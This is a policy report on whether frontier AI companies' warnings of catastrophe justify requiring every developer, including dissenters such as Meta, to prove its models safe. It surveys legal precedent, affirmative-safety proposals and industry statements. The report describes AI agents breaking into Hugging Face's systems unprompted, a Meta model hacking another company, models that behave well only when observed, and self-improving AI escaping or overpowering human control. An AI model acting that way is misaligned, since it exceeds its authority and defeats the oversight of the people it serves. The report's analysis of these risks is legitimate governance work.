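# Dissenting AI developers and whether some firms' risk concessions bind an industry

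## The argument from developers' own warnings, and the step that dissent calls into question

A few companies build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are at or near the top in capability at a given time. Leaders of some of these companies say publicly that the technology could cause mass death or permanently escape human control. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down. On December 2, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all on a single day called for strict limits.

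Advocates of regulation have built an argument on developers' own warnings. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) urged Congress to act because the builders themselves were asking to slow down. A more demanding version of the argument is that developers should have to prove their systems safe before they proceed. But several developers have never issued such a warning, and some reject the warnings outright, which raises the question of whether lawmakers can fairly put the same burden on them.

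In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or of irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. A concession is a developer's public statement that its own technology, or AI in general, could cause such a catastrophe. A conceding developer is a company whose leaders have made a concession. A dissenting developer is a company whose leaders deny the risk, deny it for their own models, rank other risks above it, or decline to address it.

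### What a burden of proof does

A burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can establish the facts. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* divides it into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade whoever decides. A party can meet the first duty and still lose because it fails to persuade.

The burden of persuasion mattered a great deal in *Schaffer v. Weast*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2005. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged his school district's plan for his schooling. A hearing judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, under the ordinary default that whoever seeks to change the status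 quo should make the case for it. The Court added that a statute can provide otherwise, and that judges sometimes shift the burden when only one side knows the relevant facts.

American law on everyday goods contains both arrangements. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the federal regulation *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), published in the eCFR, the agency may refuse if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court said the company has to demonstrate both safety and effectiveness. The company must therefore run the trials and convince the agency, and the drug stays off the market if doubt remains.

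A hammer goes on sale without anyone's approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees about 10,000 types of household goods, acts mainly after products have reached buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). To impose a safety rule, the Commission must show that the product carries an unreasonable risk of injury, that no less burdensome rule would do, and that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. A court can throw the rule out if substantial evidence does not support those findings, so a product stays on sale when the case against it is in doubt. Between 1972 and 2018 the Commission issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans.

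The two duties can also fall on different parties. A manufacturer that learns of a substantial hazard in its product must report it to the Commission at once, but the Commission still has to do the persuading if it wants to order a recall. A law requiring AI developers to hand over their test results would work in much the same way, giving the government more evidence but still leaving it to make the case for stopping anything.

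### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI be required to show that risk is below a set level before they may train or release a system. A lack of clear evidence of danger would no longer be enough. The proposal resembles the rules for drugs, though it draws more on those for nuclear power.

The developer would make its case to a regulator, which would choose the kinds of risk that count and the acceptable level for each. In the illustrative table, the limit is 1 in 100,000 each for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The table gives no time period for these limits, so it is hard to say what a developer would have to calculate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and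 colleagues, 2024) gives a more usable example, in which a system is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.

As evidence, Wasil and colleagues suggested tests of a model's outputs, studies of its internal workings and guarantees about how the developer built it. In one proposed test, the developer would have to tell apart two models that behave identically on a set of inputs, using only tools that examine the models' internals. One model follows instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that an evaluator is paying attention. Developers might also need to show that they can protect a model's trained parameters from theft, that their staff take safety seriously and that they have emergency plans.

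A developer could present all this in a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a regulator, acts on it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also placed the burden of proof on the developer, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) described an approval system in which the developer would present its safety case before development began.

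All these proposals face the difficulty that experts have not known how to show that an advanced AI system is safe. Miotti and Wasil (2023) acknowledged this in *Taking control*, which proposed prohibiting training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer could show affirmative evidence of safety. Buhl and colleagues reached a similar view a year later about future systems with more dangerous capabilities. When *Reframing the burden of proof*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, called for developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt, one commenter answered that this amounted to banning AI development. The post's author thought the two demands were quite different, and another commenter preferred the term "burden of evidence".

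Part of that dispute is about how much proof is enough, rather than who must supply it. The FDA applies its safety criteria differently to drugs for life-threatening illnesses, but the company still carries the burden of proof. Still, the commenter had a point about consequences. In *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court expected the evidence to be evenly balanced in very few cases. With AI, the methods of proof are immature, so inconclusive evidence could be the normal result, and who bears the burden would then largely determine whether a project goes ahead. A company that never conceded any danger has good reason to ask why it should bear that burden.

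### The argument and the missing premise

Wasil and colleagues open their paper with developers' own words. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Amodei had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent. The paper also cites independent scientists and a declaration by 28 countries, so its case does not depend on the companies alone. The argument from concessions by themselves is narrower:

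1. This developer says that its technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. Whoever exposes other people to a danger of that kind should show that the activity is safe before going ahead.
3. Therefore this developer should bear the burden of proof.

The second premise is a moral claim, and the hammer example shows that it cannot hold for every danger, though it is more plausible for catastrophes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission collects injury reports from dozens of emergency rooms, looks for patterns and arranges recalls. This works only if the early harms are small enough to learn from and someone can still withdraw the product. Both conditions may fail for an AI system that has escaped human control.

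There is also a gap between the first two premises, since the first is about what a developer says and the second is about what it does. A company could be wrong about its own technology, or could exaggerate. The duty follows from the statement only if the statement is true (or likely enough to be true), or if the company may be held to its words either way.

Even with that gap closed, the conclusion covers a single company. If three developers have made concessions, the argument can run three times and produce three burdens. It says nothing about a fourth developer that has made none. That Amodei and others often speak of AI in general does not help. A person can make a claim about everyone on the street without committing the neighbors to it. To arrive at "all developers", the argument needs a further premise:

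4. Whatever justifies the burden for a conceding developer is also true of every other developer of comparable systems.

Whether anyone should accept this premise depends on what a concession contributes in the first place.

### Consent, evidence or a sign of reasonableness

A concession might work as consent. A company that calls its product potentially catastrophic can hardly complain when the government asks it to show otherwise, just as people cannot complain when others hold them to a promise. On this reading, it matters little whether the warning is correct. But consent binds only the party that gives it, so the fourth premise fails. It may not even bind that party very tightly, because a company that asks for limits on the whole industry has agreed to carry a burden alongside its rivals, not to carry it alone. And if only the developers that conceded the risk bore the burden, every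 company's lawyers would advise it to stop issuing warnings.

A concession may instead be evidence. Developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and their warnings may reflect that knowledge. Evidence does not need anyone's agreement: if one company's statement is informative about another company's models, the other company's objection does not make it less so. How far it reaches then depends on how similar the models are, and on why the first company spoke. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cited experts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. A warning that also serves the speaker's interests is weaker evidence than one that only costs it something. (Courts have their own rules on when they may use one party's admission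 against another; those come later.)

On a more modest reading, the concession shows only that a legislature can reasonably require proof of safety when people who build a technology say that it could be catastrophic. The general rule that the legislature passes then binds companies, and the concession is one of the reasons for passing it. Drug law already works this way. The FDA's list of grounds for refusing an application does not mention whether the company believes its drug to be dangerous, and a manufacturer that was entirely confident would still have to run the trials. On this reading, advocates of the fourth premise have to justify a category, such as "developers of models above a certain capability", rather than apply one company's statement to another, and they can use evidence from many sources to do so.

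The following sections test all three readings. A dissenting developer can dismiss an appeal to consent just by pointing out that it never consented, but it has to answer the other two readings with its own arguments.

### What each kind of dissent would rebut

Some dissenters deny the risk altogether. Izaguirre reported that Donald Trump, who is not a developer, called fears about AI a "hoax". If this view is correct, it damages the argument more than any other kind of dissent, because no one is exposing others to catastrophic danger. The second premise then has nothing to apply to, and the developers who concede the risk are wrong about their own products. Only the appeal to consent would remain, and a government that held companies to a mistaken warning would be enforcing a pointless rule.

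Deniers sometimes also call the argument circular because it assumes AI is dangerous in order to explain why developers must prove it safe. I don't find the drug example circular, since regulators ask for proof of safety without first establishing that the particular drug is harmful.

The objection has more force against grouping AI with drugs and reactors. Most new technologies never had to pass such a test, so that grouping needs a justification.

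Other dissenters accept that a catastrophe is possible but give another danger more weight. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so strict safety rules would leave the public with a narrow, controlled service while insiders kept full access and enormous advantages. The critics in Revell's *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (2026) worried about innovation, competition and China. If these dissenters are right, the first premise still holds and the danger remains, but the "should" in the second premise is wrong because demanding proof would do more harm than it prevents. This objection applies to the rule for every company, including developers that concede the risk, so it cannot justify exempting one company alone. It is also a matter of degree. Wasil and colleagues list concentration of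 power among the risks that a regulator should limit, so a regulator could weigh that danger too when designing the rule.

A company may also accept that some AI could be catastrophic but deny that its own models could be, perhaps because they are less capable. If the company is right, this rebuts the fourth premise in its case but leaves the rest of the argument standing. But the denial is a factual claim about particular models, and the company is best placed to support it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of this type, called an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and that tests show it stays below certain levels of capability. A company with good evidence for its denial could therefore satisfy an affirmative safety rule, possibly at modest cost. Without such evidence, the denial is only an assertion, and the dispute returns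 to who loses when the facts are unclear.

A company that declines to discuss catastrophic risk does not rebut other companies' warnings, because it has made no claim that could be correct. General assurances about safety do little more. At the New York City Council hearing that Izaguirre covered, staff from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stressed their focus on safety, and a listener could not have told from that alone which of their employers had warned of catastrophe. A silent company cannot be said to have consented, but its silence does not affect what can be inferred about its models from other companies' warnings, or whether a legislature may include it in a general rule.

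## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concede, and how Meta's leaders answer

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed it, but none of Meta's leaders did.

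The three chief executives gave their job titles but signed as individuals. The sentence they signed is about AI in general, with no mention of a specific model, company or date and no request for a law. Someone could have signed it in good faith while believing that the danger was decades away or would come from another company's laboratory. Later statements from these companies are more specific about how things could go wrong.

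### Amodei's essays

Amodei's 38-page essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on January 26, 2026, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he thought legislation should start by requiring every frontier company to be open about its practices. Such a law would be modest compared with the danger he described, and it would leave the burden of persuasion with the government.

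By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That falls short of mass death, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his own company, Anthropic.

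Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a sequel on November 30. In that sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

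This passage qualifies Amodei's older estimate of 10 to 25 percent. If the odds depend on developers' choices, a single figure averages over careful and careless developers and is a poor guide to any one of them. The concession is conditional, but that hardly weakens the case for affirmative safety. If the danger depends on how a company builds its models, a regulator has good reason to ask each company to show how it builds them. Amodei himself now proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

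Anthropic has also delayed its next model, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. (A model is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intend.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay. This looks a little like affirmative safety, since waiting was the default until the company improved, but Anthropic set the standard itself and judges whether it has met it.

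Some critics think Amodei still concedes too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their job.

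Amodei publishes the essays on his personal website and writes mostly as "I". But he also announces Anthropic's decisions and commitments in them, so it would be odd to treat the warnings as private opinions.

### Pacing the Frontier

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no equivalent of these essays, but many of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement published on July 28, 2026. Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance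 tools for pacing the frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the signatory list saved on the first day. It lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later. These are small fractions of the companies' staff. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared early signatures with employee numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Senior people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed at a much higher rate.

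Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said in its endorsement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

There is less evidence for Google DeepMind as a company. Its chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety and alignment signed, and SmarterX lists DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as a signer, but SmarterX and Mowshowitz mention official endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement, and one Google signer, Stephanie Chan, wrote that he has publicly supported the ability to slow down. Google DeepMind also joined the call for strict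 limits that VandeHei and Allen reported. This is enough to count it as a conceding developer, mainly because of what Hassabis has signed.

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" commits people to less than the headlines might suggest. Mowshowitz, who admired the statement, noted that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks, and he thought this ambiguity was deliberate and wise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, disliked the statement because of its ambiguity. He pointed out that "address emerging risks" could refer to models breaking into other companies today or to future machines replacing humanity.

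The signers' comments support both of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal", especially without international governance. The signers all believe that people might lose control of AI systems and should prepare for it. This concession is about AI in general, and most of them made it in their own names.

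In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, rejected the charge that signers wanted to hype their products or capture regulators. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. An engineer's signature is harder to explain as lobbying than a company's endorsement, although employees may own shares.

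Politicians soon used the statement to support more ambitious goals. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, cited the builders' warnings and recent incidents in support of "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Some signers would agree with the congressman, but in the statement they asked for tools that governments might one day use.

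### Meta's earlier answers

For years, Meta's best-known reply was flat denial. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then the company's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous", and told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of that year to start his own company. It is hard to tell whether Meta's management ever shared his view, since he was giving his opinion as a scientist.

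Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had already taken a different line in a public letter of July 2025. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight", VentureBeat reported. He wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. But he accepted that safety would be critical and suggested that Meta would be careful about what it released openly, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. A year earlier, he had called open source necessary for a good future with AI, partly because it prevents a few companies from holding all the power, according to Fortune (2025).

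### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg set out the full argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10, 2026. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days earlier.

He argues that people's interests conflict, so any single AI system would have to favor some of them over others, and technical work cannot remove the conflict. He therefore finds what he calls the conventional view "fundamentally flawed". That view holds that researchers who take enough time can align the technology and produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He wants to handle AI the way democracies handle conflicting interests, by letting rival people and institutions check one another.

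Zuckerberg supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their systems.

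He then applies the idea to AI itself, under the heading "Alignment With People and Addressing Existential Risk". He describes the worry that AI could gain enough power to put "humanity in peril". His solution is as many agents as possible, each aligned with its owner's goals, that "check and compete with each other" as people and businesses do in an economy. Several frontier laboratories whose models have different values would strengthen the balance. In his view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, even in the name of safety.

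Finally, Zuckerberg writes that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models race ahead. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem than any specific issue in AI's development. He doesn't discuss the burden of proof by name, but he would presumably object that a developer that had to prove its model safe before release would release it later, and that in the meantime powerful AI would be in fewer hands and foreign rivals would catch up.

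Zuckerberg also concedes a good deal in the essay. He lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and, "ultimately", keeping superintelligence under human control among the concerns Meta means to address. He proposes that laboratories give the government copies of new models partway through training, so that it can strengthen critical systems early. He accepts that taking more time over new risks may be safer when American companies are far enough ahead. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This could amount to a burden of proof inside the company, but Zuckerberg controls Meta, which limits how independent of him the directors can be.

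For society at large, he prefers to wait for signs of harm, an approach that, as with consumer products, works only if the first harms are small. On biological and chemical weapons, he calls for humility because there are few precedents, and says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". He also says laboratories should coordinate and adjust if self-improving systems show any sign of harmful behavior.

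### Whether rival agents can stand in for control

Critics attacked the essay on several grounds. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argued that access to AI does not give people power over it, since one of the world's largest platforms would still supply the personal agents. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the choice between a controlling elite and Meta's free distribution false, because governments could also require independent audits or make companies liable for harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told reporters that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He wanted governments to arrange a pause and steer development toward AI tools that people can control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

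Spreading power around does not show that anyone can control the systems that hold it, and this is the objection that matters most to the question of proof. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who criticized the 2025 letter, had said on leaving the company that no laboratory had a solution to alignment. If that is still true, a billion personal agents may not do what their owners want. The lawyers in Zuckerberg's example check one another because each faithfully serves a client. Agents that ran on the same few models could also share the same flaw, and having many of them would then offer little protection. Amodei wrote that the agents in the incident that alarmed him behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", though they were all working for one company, and agents with different owners might behave differently.

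Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But people can only scrutinize the behavior they see. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Mass adoption would be good evidence that agents are useful and pleasant to deal with, but weak evidence that they would still behave well once they had the chance to take control. If they didn't, billions of people would already depend on them by the time anyone found out.

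Zuckerberg himself describes another way the balance could fail. A self-improving AI, he writes, might find ways to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's computing capacity, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He hopes to prevent this by building so much capacity that the "significant majority" of it can serve people's own goals.

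As a rough calculation, if the self-improving system has a share *s* of the world's computing capacity and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs the rest of the world when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 100, about 1 percent of capacity is enough. If people kept 90 percent and left the system 10, it would still outweigh them by about 11 to 1. The majority that Zuckerberg wants is therefore no protection unless the efficiency gains quickly reach everyone else's agents too. They might, since he also says that competitors copy innovations within months, but a system that is improving itself may get far ahead in that time.

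Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is still reasonable, and some people who want a slowdown share it. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed "Pacing the Frontier" but warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems. A safety rule that applied only at release could have that effect. A rule that also applied to training, as affirmative safety does, would cover the models that laboratories keep for themselves, which is the case Zuckerberg considers the most dangerous.

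### Warning and building anyway

Zuckerberg also uses the warnings to criticize the companies that issue them. He cannot see why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future". Many people outside the industry have asked the same question. If the companies don't act on their warnings, perhaps they don't believe them, in which case the warnings are poor evidence.

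Amodei replies that other people, including authoritarian states, will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company near the front can pull the others toward better practices. This is a convenient belief for the head of an AI company, but Zuckerberg reasons in a similar way about the technology that worries him. He writes that any laboratory that refuses to let its AI direct substantial computing power toward improving itself "will inherently fall behind", so Meta needs enough capacity to do this and remain competitive. The same passage describes how such a system could overpower everyone. He evidently thinks a person can see danger in a technology and still have reason to build it, so he can't consistently treat the same behavior in his rivals as a sign of bad faith.

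If companies build what they fear because of competition, none of them is likely to accept a burden of proof that its rivals do not bear. This is why Amodei and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" want governments involved.

### Who speaks for Meta

Thirteen days before the essay came out, "Pacing the Frontier" already had 62 signers from Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI laboratory, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, also signed. She commented that pacing would be a "heavy-handed" measure that the world may never need, but that nobody can safely invent the tools for it in the middle of a crisis. Michael Tontchev, who leads Meta's platform for safety evaluations, expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years and thought that the means of controlling it were "not on track to be ready".

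These views are partly compatible with Zuckerberg's essay. Someone could want a way to slow AI development and still think it wrong to use it this year, which is roughly Song's position. The signers and Zuckerberg disagree more sharply about what keeps people safe. The signers want governments to be able to slow the automation of AI research, while Zuckerberg wants Meta and others to keep up with it and relies on competition among many agents for safety.

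Whether Meta has conceded the risk depends on what the concession is for. If a concession works as consent, only someone with authority over the company can give it. A Meta signer, Mathieu Lariviere, added the usual disclaimer that he did not speak for the company, and Zhao's job title does not give him the power to commit Meta to a regulatory burden that its chief executive opposes. If employees' signatures were enough, Microsoft and Amazon would also have conceded the risk, since an employee of each signed, and hardly any large company would be left to dissent.

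As evidence, though, the staff's view may count for more than the chief executive's. Researchers who test models for dangerous behavior know better than most people what those models can do, and disagreeing with the person who runs the company may put them at some risk. Zuckerberg's optimism suits a business that hopes to give everyone an AI agent. But Zhao's signature alone doesn't show whether Zhao was thinking of Meta's models or another company's, and 62 people who chose to sign are not a representative sample of Meta's researchers. A legislature can weigh both what the chief scientist signed and what the chief executive wrote without deciding which of them speaks for Meta.

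### Where Meta stands now

Meta remained publicly active on safety after August. It had refused in 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, but on September 29, 2026, it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that he circulated the draft. The single-page accord calls for four layers of safety controls at laboratories, with no penalties or timetable. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept. His remarks that day, as reported in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, were about auditing, controls and public confidence, and did not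 change his order of priorities.

Zuckerberg had ranked the dangers the same way in August, when he told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta therefore dissents by ranking another danger higher. LeCun denied the risk outright, but Zuckerberg treats the loss of human control as something that could happen and that companies must prevent. He also does not claim that Meta's models are too weak to matter, which would be hard to reconcile with his promise of superintelligence for billions of people.

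Meta therefore disputes the first premise of the argument from concessions less than the company's reputation suggests. Zuckerberg comes close to granting it in the passage on self-improving AI, and he says that Meta will pursue that technology too. He disputes the second premise, that a developer should have to show safety first. To win that argument, he would need evidence that powerful agents keep one another in check, which no one can fully test before such agents exist.

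## Open-weight companies and Chinese labs

Seventeen days before Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta signed an open letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Some of the companies that play down the warnings publish such models, and so do the leading Chinese developers. But several of the letter's signers have issued warnings of their own, so supporting open weights does not necessarily mean rejecting the warnings.

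### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free, downloadable model that rivaled the best American ones. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. On July 24 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke out against a ban by sharing a letter in his first post on X.

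Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text of the letter and lists the more than 270 organizations that had signed it by August 3. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google, SpaceX and the French developer Mistral. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), OpenAI signed after the first group.

In much of the letter, the signers argue that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect open models to increase competition among sellers of models, chips and cloud services, and to reduce dependence on a single supplier.

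The signers accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signers don't think this justifies a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models to find and fix weaknesses. They also argue that outside researchers can examine an open model, while a closed one can fail without anyone outside the company noticing.

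The letter doesn't mention extinction or AI escaping human control, so the signers didn't deny either risk by signing it. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. This would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a restriction. They would have to show the harm first, much as the Consumer Product Safety Commission must before it regulates a consumer product.

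This position is hard to reconcile with what the signers concede about release. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense if someone can withdraw the product afterwards. One of the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. No developer could do that with weights that thousands of strangers had already copied. The case for proof before release is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones, whatever their developers believe about catastrophe.

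However, the same incident supports the signers on another point. The models that broke in were closed, and Hugging Face, also a signer, detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Forlini doubted that principle was the main motive on any side. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, a software company that builds on other developers' models, would welcome the downward pressure that open models put on prices. OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models a company can offer. These interests are a reason to give the letter less weight as evidence about safety, but they don't show that its arguments are wrong. Anthropic also has an interest, since it sells closed models that compete with free ones.

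### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defense would take several years even if things went well.

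The word "necessarily" makes the signers' position sound firmer than it is. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, although they stated without hedging that open models broaden defensive capability. The biology example still counts against them. Their argument about defense comes from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it in days, which nobody can do for the human immune system.

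Amodei wanted tests to settle the question. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective. He did not say in the post what should happen if the tests are inconclusive, so his proposal creates a duty to produce evidence but leaves open who bears the burden of persuasion.

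Amodei, the industry's best-known source of warnings, also ranks a danger of concentrated power first, at least among national security concerns. He wrote that his primary concern in that area was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. Misuse and serious alignment problems were his secondary concern. This makes it harder to treat Zuckerberg's ranking of risks as dissent. The two differ more over what follows from the ranking, because Amodei still wants mandatory tests before release.

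### Signing both letters

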